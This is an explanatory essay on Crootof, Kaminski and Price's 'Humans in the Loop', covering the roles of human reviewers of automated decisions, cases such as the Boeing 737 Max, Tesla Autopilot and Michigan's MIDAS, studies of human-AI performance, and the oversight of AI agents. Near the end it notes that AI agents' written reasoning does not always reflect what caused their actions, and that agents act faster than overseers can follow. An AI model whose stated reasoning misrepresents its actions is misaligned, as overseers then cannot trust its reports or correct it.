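# Crootof, Kaminski and Price's "Humans in the Loop" and the limits of human oversight mandates

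## The article and the mistake it identifies

A human in the loop is a person who takes part in a decision that an algorithm makes or helps to make. Examples include a doctor who reads a machine's diagnosis before treating a patient and a commander who decides whether to fire at a target that software has recommended. Lawmakers worried about automated decisions often require such a person. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, has compiled more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of such algorithms. In *Humans in the Loop*, published in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers rarely specify what role the person should play or make sure that the person can play it.

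All three authors teach law in the United States, and they disagree about automation. Nicholson Price, who works on health law, has argued that medical AI will do tremendous good and that physicians often won't improve on it. Rebecca Crootof, who writes about weapons and the law of war, has concluded that autonomous weapons will inevitably make mistakes, with horrific consequences. Margot Kaminski, a privacy scholar, grants that human decisions are often flawed but doubts that algorithms are necessarily better, since they rest on human decisions too. In a footnote, Crootof calls Price's outlook "Pollyannaish, techno-utopian", and Price says the other two have the outlook of a "skeptical, progress-hating monster".

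The article argues that if policymakers are going to regulate hybrid systems, in which a human and a machine work on a decision together, they need to do it better. It takes no position on whether a person or an algorithm should make any given decision. Crootof, Kaminski and Price agree on the diagnosis despite their very different expectations, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on liking or disliking machines.

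Crootof and colleagues list four contributions. They show that much law already governs humans in the loop, name a common error in that law, the "MABA-MABA trap", and set out nine roles that a person in the loop might serve. They also recommend regulating the whole human-machine system, using human factors engineering, the discipline that designs equipment, training and work around what people can and cannot reliably do.

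### Who counts as being in the loop

"Humans in the Loop" defines a human in the loop narrowly, as an individual involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm. Writers on automation usually distinguish this person from a human "on" the loop, who oversees the process, and from a process with humans "off" the loop, which has neither. Suppose a company uses software to scan résumés and video interviews and to reject weak candidates. If no one reviews the rejections or supervises the software, humans are off the loop. A recruiter who can change or approve an individual rejection is in the loop. Crootof and colleagues also count many people whom others would place on the loop as in it, because an overseer who can intervene in a particular decision meets their definition.

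The definition does not require the person to be good at the job. Other scholars require the person to have some meaningful influence over the outcome, as Crootof and Kaminski both did in earlier work. "Humans in the Loop" deliberately omits this condition because laws regularly install people who can only rubber-stamp a result, and a definition that excluded them would hide the problem the article is about.

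Crootof, Kaminski and Price adopt this definition but call it misleading. It fits how lawmakers think, but it covers only one person at one moment and ignores everyone else involved. Humans also design the system, choose its training data, define the problem it addresses and decide how to use its output. An autonomous truck has no driver, yet engineers set its confidence thresholds, employers decide to deploy it and city officials lay out the streets it must navigate. A lawmaker who sees only the person at the final step will tend to regulate only that person, who can do no more than the system allows.

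Whether a human is in the loop depends on how one defines the task, even when the equipment is the same. "Humans in the Loop" illustrates this with an elevator, an example borrowed from the legal scholar Meg Jones. If the task is moving the car up and down in response to a request, no human is in the loop, since elevator operators are gone. If the task includes choosing a floor and deciding when to call the car, the passenger makes most of the decisions and the machine carries them out.

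The same choice of description matters for weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that any definition of autonomous weapons should be based on the functions of selecting and attacking targets. That leaves the people who build, train or use target-recommendation software outside the loop, although their work can have lethal results. It also suggests that a rule requiring only a human in the loop has a weakness, because an organisation can partly meet it by redescribing the task.

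### The law of the loop

Crootof and colleagues use "the law of the loop" to mean all law that affects whether people are involved in automated decisions and what they can do there, including law written without algorithms in mind. This law works in four ways.

Some laws require a human to be involved. For example, only certain licensed professionals may write prescriptions, so software that recommends a drug needs a person to prescribe it. Legislators wrote such rules before automated prescribers existed, and they can make exceptions. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's press release *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first state-approved US program in which an AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription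 Renewals* (2026), and physicians review the system's output for the first 250 patients. For these renewals, the human's role has changed from meeting a legal requirement to checking the system's early performance.

Other laws encourage human involvement by making it cheaper for developers to include a human. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision software from the legal category of "medical device", which spares it costly review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the developer intends a health professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the software. Crootof and colleagues illustrate the incentive with Sepsis Watch, a Duke University system that warns clinicians of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They quote Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, who recount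 in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020) that they worked closely with regulatory officials to make sure the system qualified as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. Because the condition concerns the developer's intention, software can meet it even if no clinician actually reviews the basis for its recommendations.

That example is out of date. The FDA's 2022 guidance narrowed the exemption to exclude software that supports time-critical decisions, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022). TechTarget reported that the agency listed sepsis prediction tools among the software it would treat as devices. Sepsis Watch estimates the chance of sepsis within the next four hours and updates every hour, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*,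 a study of its use at Duke. When the law review article appeared in 2023, a new tool of this kind would probably have needed FDA review.

The agency revised its guidance again in January 2026, this time mostly to loosen it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA's commissioner presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation", and that the agency skipped public comment. The four statutory conditions for the exemption stand. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must:

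- not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors;
- work from ordinary medical information;
- offer recommendations to a professional without directing that person's judgment;
- let the professional review the basis for those recommendations independently.

The biggest change is for software that gives a single answer, such as one specific antibiotic, when previously it had to give a list of options. Such software still fails the third condition, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against it if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Time pressure used to count under both the third and fourth conditions, but now counts only under the fourth. Sepsis alarms remain devices.

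The FDA's reasoning about time rests on automation bias, the tendency of people to defer too much to a machine's output. The agency describes two forms, following bad advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. Both get worse in an emergency, when a clinician has no time to consider anything else. The FDA does ask whether the human can do the job, which Crootof and colleagues do not find in most of the law of the loop, but it asks mainly through labels and statements of intended use. At the agency's public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said it had no specific recommendations on what usability testing would show that clinicians can review a recommendation independently.

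Law can also discourage human involvement, and the main example in "Humans in the Loop" is the law's silence on automated stock trading. Algorithms complete the vast majority of stock trades, some in millionths of a second, and a firm that put a person into each trade would lose to its rivals. The Securities and Exchange Commission could require a human signature on every trade but hasn't, which the article calls a policy choice. That may be right, but if silence counts as law, then almost every automated process falls under the law of the loop. A more direct example is the National Security Agency, which reportedly kept people away from the material it collected on the theory that a machine's review was not a "search" under the Fourth Amendment.

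Finally, the law could prohibit a human from taking part. Crootof, Kaminski and Price knew of no such ban in 2023, though the legal scholar Orly Lobel had proposed some for cases where human involvement would add error and bias. The nearest precedents are mandatory sentencing laws and the tables that set compensation for workplace injuries, which narrow human discretion without removing the human.

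### The MABA-MABA trap

The name "MABA-MABA" comes from an old way of dividing work between what "Men Are Better At" and what "Machines Are Better At." In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed the strengths of each. He considered machines better at routine and repetitive work and humans better at improvising. Engineers have argued about the "Fitts list" ever since. Crootof and colleagues think policymakers still reason from it, mostly without knowing it.

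The reasoning starts from real differences between algorithms and people. Algorithms are fast and consistent, and a hospital can make a thousand copies of one for less than it costs to train a thousand oncologists. They also tend to fail on cases unlike their training data. People get tired and contradict themselves, but they can notice when a rule doesn't fit a case. The details change as machines improve, and "Humans in the Loop" qualifies its own comparison with "at present."

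Policymakers see that humans and machines each have strengths the other lacks, and mistakenly infer that a system containing both will have the strengths of both. It may just as well have the weaknesses of both. A slow human can hold up a fast machine, and a biased human can undo the machine's consistency. The combination also fails in ways that neither would alone, because each changes how the other works.

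Automation bias is one such failure, since people can defer to a machine's advice only when they have it. Another is fading skill. People who seldom do a task by hand get worse at it, and the cases the machine leaves to them are the unusual ones, which need the most skill. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Asking a person to catch a system's errors is also somewhat circular when the organisation installed the system because it outperforms people.

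Bad handoffs are easiest to see in driving. US safety regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. A human may well be better than software at dealing with strange highway debris, but not with under a second's notice. Crootof, Kaminski and Price suggest that Tesla may have intended the driver to take the blame, and they point to Elon Musk's repeated claims that Autopilot was not active at the moment of collision. The timing alone doesn't establish Tesla's motive, but it does show that the driver had no real chance to correct anything.

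A confusing interface can lead even a trained crew to make mistakes. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. The captain distrusted a new navigation system and had switched it to manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering between stations by accident. A notice showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither of the two helmsmen realised it was the wrong one. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later bought a modified version of the system for its other destroyers.

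Hybrid systems do not always do worse. "Humans in the Loop" mentions "centaur" chess, in which teams of humans and computers for a time beat either playing alone, and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's case for using AI to augment people instead of replacing them. But it argues that such results take design. Its account of what lawmakers believe is a weaker part of the argument. Crootof, Kaminski and Price write that regulators "presumably" and "likely" expect the best of both worlds, and they infer this largely from the laws themselves. A legislature might want a human present for reasons unrelated to performance, such as the dignity of the person affected, and then it would not have fallen into the trap.

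### The Boeing 737 Max

Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Crootof and colleagues use the crashes to show how a hybrid system fails and how quickly people blame those nearest the controls, as Boeing at first blamed the pilots. The case is not an example of careless legal drafting, since no lawmaker had added the pilots as an afterthought.

Investigators then found a design flaw in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the aircraft's automated flight-control software. They also found that Boeing had knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS. As a result, the training materials for pilots lacked adequate information about the system. Boeing had also considered but rejected a warning light that would come on if MCAS failed to activate, from which pilots would at least have learned that the system existed.

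Each of these failures made the next one harder to catch. Pilots were supposed to catch the automation's errors, but they could hardly diagnose a fault in software that nobody had properly described to them. Indonesian investigators assigned part of the blame for the first crash to pilots and ground crew, and Crootof, Kaminski and Price allow for this by writing that the fatal flaw was "not (just) pilot error". A rule requiring a pilot in the cockpit would have changed nothing, since both aircraft had one, but honest disclosure to the regulator and better training might have made a difference.

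Moving the blame from the pilots to the company did not lead to a criminal conviction. The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States in 2021, then agreed in May 2025 to drop the case. Under that deal, Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families and safety measures (Associated Press in Fortune, 2025). Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, saying he had no authority to reject the deal even though it "fails to secure the necessary accountability". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026) and declined in May to rehear the families' appeals (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

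## Deciding what the human is there to do

The pilots of the 737 Max had a clear job, which was to fly the aircraft and take over if the automation failed. Laws that add a person to an automated decision rarely specify that person's job, so Crootof and colleagues begin their recommendations by asking policymakers to state what they want the person to do. Without a stated purpose, nobody can tell whether the person is improving the system or whether the law has worked.

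Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine roles, and one person often fills several. Some roles have nothing to do with accuracy, and a regulator might knowingly accept a less accurate system to have a human fill them. The last column of the table shows what each role requires of the person. Entries marked "inferred" are not in the article but follow from the purposes it describes.

| Role | Purpose | Example | What the person needs |
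|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, adapt a rule to an unusual situation, or counteract bias | A reviewer checks a fraud accusation before the state acts on it | Power to change the result; for unusual situations and bias, also facts the system lacks (inferred) |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive | Skill, warning and a working override (inferred) |
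| Justificatory | Give reasons that make a decision legitimate | An official explains a refusal of parole | Insight into the machine's decision, but no power to change it |
| Dignitary | Respect the person whom the decision affects | A judge, instead of a program, sentences a defendant | Authority to decide, or the means to listen and respond (inferred) |
| Accountability | Make someone answer for the outcome | A physician takes responsibility for a diagnosis that software suggested | Power, information, judgment and time, if the blame is to be fair; a "liability sponge" need only be present |
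| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | A reviewer's signature completes a checklist | Visibility (inferred) |
| Friction | Slow the system or its spread | A trader approves each automated trade | A step that the machine cannot skip (inferred) |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a job | A driver stays in an automated truck | Presence |
| Interface | Help people use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result | Knowledge of the software and its users (inferred) |

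Any of these people could satisfy a law that only requires human involvement. But an official can explain decisions well without the power to change them, while someone whose job is to correct them is useless without it.

### Correcting the machine

Michigan's unemployment agency ran software called MIDAS that made plain factual errors nobody checked. It flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many never looked at, and began taking their wages and tax refunds if they did not answer. A later audit found that 93 percent of the accusations no human had reviewed were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a human had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap only roughly measures how much human review helped. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

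A machine can also apply a sound rule to someone it doesn't fit. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions will be available if needed. That assumption is reasonable for most patients, but the estimate doesn't hold for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, or in a clinic that has no blood. Rechecking the software's calculations wouldn't reveal the problem, so the reviewer needs to know the patient or the clinic.

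The human's role affects whom a law should put in the loop. A clerk with the same file, or even a second program, might catch a factual error. Adapting a rule to a person requires facts that may not be in the file and the authority to depart from an answer that is right in general. But if every case becomes an exception, the system stops treating like cases alike and loses the efficiency of a general rule. It also loses accuracy when the human is mistaken.

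Bias is harder for one person in the loop to correct, because it often shows only across many cases. Facial recognition software has made more errors on Black women than on white men. An officer checking one match may catch an error in it, but someone has to compare many matches to find that pattern.

### Taking the blame

Some critics of automation fear that people will hand difficult decisions to algorithms to escape responsibility for the results. Keeping a human in the loop gives others someone to hold responsible. Crootof and colleagues think this can be fair if the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A physician who treats software's advice as one input among several before deciding would qualify.

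A person can also be blamed without having had any real control. Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge". Elish's related term, the "moral crumple zone", compares the human to the part of a car that collapses to protect its occupants. Blaming the human protects the technology and the reputations of those who designed, bought or deployed it. Even someone who deserves part of the blame can be a crumple zone if blaming them draws attention away from others who could have prevented the accident.

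The article's leading example is the last-second handoff by Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. Crootof and colleagues write that Autopilot handed back control less than one second before impact in each of sixteen crashes, all into emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gave that figure only as an average in *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), so some of the handoffs may have come earlier.

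The driver was also responsible for braking before the handoff. In the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. So these drivers could have intervened, and on average they had more time to do it than the handoff alone suggests. But they weren't paying attention, and NHTSA wanted to know how far Tesla's design was responsible for that. It noted that a driver's misuse of a system doesn't rule out a defect, particularly when the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse.

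NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which followed a review of 956 crashes with initial reports of Autopilot use, attributed much of the responsibility to the system's design. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where the regulator could time the hazard, an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds ahead. But the drivers had met Tesla's monitoring requirements and were still not paying enough attention. Autopilot resisted manual steering, and its automatic steering switched off when a driver adjusted the wheel, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The name also suggested that the driver was not in control. Tesla had filed a recall in December 2023 covering every model equipped with Autopilot.

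In August 2025, a Miami jury also divided the blame for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver, George McGee, had dropped his phone, and Tesla argued that he was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). The jury held McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share, Reuters (2025) reported, while Tesla owes about $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's commentary on the case, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), warns that blaming the driver may not work with juries.

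Tesla has appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages, according to a Chinese news report (快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). One verdict can't show how courts usually treat drivers, and Crootof and colleagues cite research finding that US judges regularly blame the human in the loop for accidents involving robots. Here the jury put most of the blame on the driver but still held Tesla partly responsible.

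### Dignity and the appearance of a human

Some people think a machine wrongs a person simply by making an important decision about them. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave sees behind European limits on automated decisions a worry that software treats a person as a "data shadow", an object made of records. In the strong version of the argument, a human decision-maker shows respect just by being human. In a weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find "perhaps more palatable", the human matters because of what they do, such as taking account of unusual circumstances or letting people contest a decision.

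Suppose a person decides one benefits claim and a program decides another. Both claimants have the same chance to respond, and both get the same result for the same reasons. On the strong view, the second claimant is still wronged. On the weaker view, the second claimant is not, so a state that could build such a program would have no dignitary reason to keep a human.

Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar who writes about automated prediction, calls the strong view "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic", but calling a view outdated doesn't show that it is wrong. To protect dignity, he proposes assuring people that the process is precise, effective and free of discrimination. Those assurances might satisfy someone who worries about bad decisions, but they don't answer someone who objects to a machine deciding at all, however well it decides.

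The strong view has a different problem, because if a human's presence is enough, then even a clerk who can't change anything satisfies it. Its defenders can reply that such a clerk isn't really deciding, but then the law has to give the human real authority, and the strong view requires much more than a human's presence.

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, explain why involving a human who has no power over a decision can be worse than involving no one. They distinguish between having meaningful influence over a decision and appearing to have it. When a person seems to be in charge but the machine has full control, they call it "skeuomorphic humanity", after designs that imitate an older form. An example is the clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only answer complaints with "that's all the computer will let me do." People who don't know that the machine decides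 can suffer an injury to their dignity and lose a meaningful chance to contest the decision. The public also can't debate whether to automate a decision if it doesn't realise that a machine already makes it.

The opposite mismatch, "faux automation", hides a human behind a system that looks automatic, such as a robot that a remote driver secretly steers. Both mismatches mislead people, but a law that only requires a human to be present encourages the first.

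Organisations have a reason to include a human for show. Crootof and colleagues cite a survey study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more. Appearances can also be worth protecting for their own sake. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of judges, who must withdraw from a case if they merely seem partial. But that rule protects public confidence by removing a judge whose impartiality is in doubt, not by misleading people as a token human does.

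### When roles conflict

One person can hold several roles. A physician who can overrule a diagnostic program may correct it, explain the result to the patient and fairly be held responsible for it. In other cases the roles conflict. Even if a program someday predicted reoffending better than a judge, a legislature might keep the judge to respect defendants' dignity. Crootof and colleagues call giving up accuracy for dignity "debatably worthwhile", and giving it up for a liability sponge "probably problematic".

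Doctors are in a harder position with NarxCare, a score that estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Many US states require doctors to consult a prescription-monitoring algorithm before prescribing controlled drugs. Appriss, the company behind NarxCare, insists that the score should not replace a doctor's diagnosis, so in principle the doctor can correct it. Doctors may have good reason to do so, since researchers worry that the tool is biased against women and wrongly flags cancer patients as people collecting prescriptions from several doctors. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing.

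Crootof and colleagues discuss this case under system design, as an example of organisations creating conflicting goals. It can also be read as a clash between roles, though they don't present it that way. The doctor is supposed to correct the score but is also the person prosecutors will hold responsible, and fear of being held responsible discourages the doctor from correcting it. The paper gives no figures on how often doctors overrule NarxCare, so the size of the effect is unclear. Accountability need not have this effect, because doctors who were held equally responsible for denying pain relief because of a bad score would have a reason to check it.

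The same role can also be described in several competing ways. Suppose a law requires an alert human at the wheel of an automated truck. The driver might be there to correct the software, on the assumption that people do better in emergencies. A union might have asked for the rule to protect jobs, or the manufacturer might want someone to blame after a crash. Evidence that the truck is safer without a driver would defeat the argument for having a human correct the software, but not the argument for protecting jobs. The public would then know, however, that it was accepting more accidents to preserve those jobs.

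Crootof and colleagues use the term "faux goals" for aims that people present as something else. Their main example is job protection presented as safety. The two aims can support each other when a worker, such as a driver, catches errors. But if a legislature hears only about safety, it may overlook other ways to improve it, such as requiring better software, which might eliminate the driver's job. The legislature could compare these options if it openly debated whether the jobs are worth keeping.

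### Functions, motives and causes

Crootof and colleagues call their list of roles illustrative, and it doesn't divide the subject cleanly. "Corrective" and "interface" describe what a person does, while "warm body" and "stand-in" describe why someone wanted a person there. The accountability role covers both a physician who fairly answers for a decision and a driver whom a company has set up to take the blame. Most of the content of the weaker dignitary argument comes from other roles, as the authors acknowledge.

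Including motives helps to expose the truck driver's three possible jobs, which a list of functions would miss. But people hide their motives, and no company will willingly declare that its driver is there to absorb liability. Crootof, Kaminski and Price expect this, and suggest that regulators apply lighter scrutiny to companies that give a well-defended account of the human's role, and impose fines or presume bad faith when companies refuse or get it wrong. A company could still write "error correction" every time, but an inspector could at least check whether the person has the power and time to correct anything.

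Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead sort humans by their causal position. The process cannot produce a decision without a constitutive human, whereas a corrective human can prevent or change the decision it produces by default. Baum and Laux compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. They reserve "in the loop" for constitutive humans, which is narrower than the law review article's definition.

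A company could require a manager to approve every rejection of a job applicant, or it could give the manager an hour to veto each rejection before the software sends it. Either way, the manager is there to correct errors and can change the result, so both arrangements fit the same roles among the paper's nine. But if the manager is out sick, rejections wait under the first arrangement and go out under the second, so a law meant to create friction needs the first.

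Requiring approval isn't always safer. Baum and Laux point out that a person who must click "approve" on every case may do it without thinking, while someone well prepared to monitor and intervene may protect people better. They also explain that a person who helps run a process may lack the distance to oversee it, even if everyone agrees that the goal is safety. Their remedies include a separate overseer who reviews patterns across decisions, and software that shows operators when their judgments differ from independent benchmarks. The separate overseer could find the uneven errors that an officer checking one face would miss, but may fall outside the law review article's definition of a human in the loop.

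The causal scheme also has gaps. A trader who slows down the market, a judge kept in sentencing out of respect for the defendant, and a worker whose union saved the job could all be gates, but their causal position would not show why they are there. Baum and Laux add a standard for human oversight, but it concerns reducing the risks that AI creates, not preserving jobs or respecting dignity as an end in itself. An official who can explain a decision but not change it is neither a gate nor a switch, yet someone refused parole may need that official to work out how to challenge the refusal.

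## Checking that the human can do it, and designing the system

Crootof and colleagues recommend that, after naming the human's role, policymakers consider the context in which the person will work and then regulate the person and the machine as one system. Context includes the existing law, the harm at stake, how fast someone must decide, and what the particular person can do. Some reviewers are experts whose employer protects whistleblowers, while others have no training, work for an organisation that likes the machine's answers, and are unlikely to change many of them.

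### Michigan's fraud findings

MIDAS, Michigan's unemployment fraud software, had an error rate of 93 percent without a human reviewer and 44 percent with one. The two figures come from different reviews, so the gap between them may not accurately measure how much a human reviewer helps.

The first comes from a partial review in 2016. The state rechecked 22,427 findings and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). In May 2017, the Associated Press (2017) compared that 93 percent with the 44 percent, while the review of cases with staff involvement was still under way. The full results appeared that August in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency had reversed 85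 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that went to an investigator, so the fairer comparison is between 85 and 44 percent.

Even this gap doesn't isolate what the investigators contributed, because nobody assigned cases to them at random. Staff had also contacted the claimants in these cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The software relied on online questionnaires and allowed ten days for an answer, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020). Some of the benefit may have come from reaching the claimants, which better letters could also have done.

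A reviewer also needs a sound method. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) broke down 6,872 reversed findings involving staff. In 72 percent, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the last five weeks of a quarter would appear to have earned $500 every week, including weeks when they were out of work and claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. An investigator who carefully followed the agency's method would have repeated the mistake, so the method had to change.

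In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people whom MIDAS had falsely accused, some of whom had lost their homes (Carr 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

### Experiments on human review

Experiments can compare people, machines and combinations of the two on the same cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

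The average combines two opposite results. When people alone beat the AI, the two together did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team ran the same experiment on different tasks. People classified bird photographs correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached only 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the machine.

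When a law adds a human reviewer to an automated system, the reviewed decisions should be compared with those of the AI alone, because the AI would otherwise decide. A study that compares people assisted by AI only with unassisted people can make the reviewer look useful even when the reviewer lowers accuracy.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, code or images. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI's performance alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The loss looks bigger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference doesn't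 show that people and AI now work together less well.

Some details did change from 2024, when neither explanations from the AI nor a division of labour made a significant difference. In the newer set, people improved more when the AI explained its output, and combinations did better when the human and the AI handled separate parts of the task. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between them may be responsible. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked only small samples of their agents' work by hand.

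Feedback may be why explanations help in some studies and not in others. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. Explanations were associated with better joint performance when participants also learned whether their decisions had been right, and with worse performance when they did not. The evidence is tentative, but it suggests a problem for the many real reviewers who don't get this feedback. For example, a recruiter who approves a rejection never sees how the applicant would have done in the job.

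### Whether reviewers reduce discrimination

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough and may perpetuate discrimination.

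A field study in Denmark was more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters could search the candidate database directly or first look at a list of candidates recommended by an AI. Those who searched without the list chose candidates more fairly by gender than the AI did, and those who looked at the list before searching produced the fairest results.

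The recruiters decided when to use the AI, often according to how difficult a vacancy seemed, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. They could also add candidates the AI had missed, whereas a reviewer who can only accept or refuse a recommendation can do much less to improve it. The database also hid names, photographs and gender.

Recent events may also affect oversight. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, found that 1,345 civil servants did not accept an algorithm's advice more readily when it matched a stereotype. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that this had made officials more alert. If so, the same officials might do worse once the memory fades.

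These experiments measured performance or bias, not whether the people affected were treated with respect. Martin and Waldman came closer by surveying people about legitimacy. The source of the data mattered more in their survey than AI's involvement, so a legislature that wants the public to accept automated decisions might gain more from controlling the data than from adding an official. But people can accept a process that fails to respect someone, so the survey doesn't measure dignity either.

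### How better AI changes the case

Crootof, Kaminski and Price described algorithms in 2023 as brittle in unusual cases, poor at norms and ethics, and often unable to give satisfying reasons. That description is dated because AI agents now carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions and write out their reasoning in ordinary language, although the stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused their actions.

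A more accurate system leaves a reviewer fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. Suppose the system is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases. The reviewer catches a fraction *c* of those errors and wrongly overturns a fraction *w* of the correct answers. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

A reviewer who catches half of a system's errors and wrongly overturns 2 percent of its correct answers reduces total errors only if the system's error rate is above about 3.8 percent. If the system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 50 and adds 18. If it makes 10, the reviewer fixes 5 and adds about 20. This calculation treats all errors as equal, but preventing one death may be worth causing twenty needless delays.

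Reviewers may also become less careful as the machine improves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. In another experiment, radiologists reading mammograms went from roughly 80 percent accuracy to between 20 and 45 percent when they received wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell.

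Better AI weakens the case for having a human correct its errors, but it doesn't affect some other reasons for keeping a human involved. Someone who thinks only a person should sentence a defendant will still think so however accurate the software becomes. A legislature may also still want a person to be accountable for the outcome.

### Reviewing AI agents

An official who reviews a risk score has one output to judge, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps, such as choosing tools, editing files and messaging other agents, faster than anyone can follow. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising such systems wears down the abilities needed to supervise them. People who must keep approving an agent's requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as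 assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Over time, people who hand over the work also lose practice at judging it.

This position paper draws on other people's studies, some of which are early or based on users' own reports, but its proposals are practical. It proposes that developers add pauses at important moments and design displays that help people recover their understanding of what the agent is doing. It also proposes that organisations rotate overseers, train them to notice fatigue, and give them ways to keep their skills. Companies have a reason to leave out the pauses, because each one slows the agent and speed is part of its appeal.

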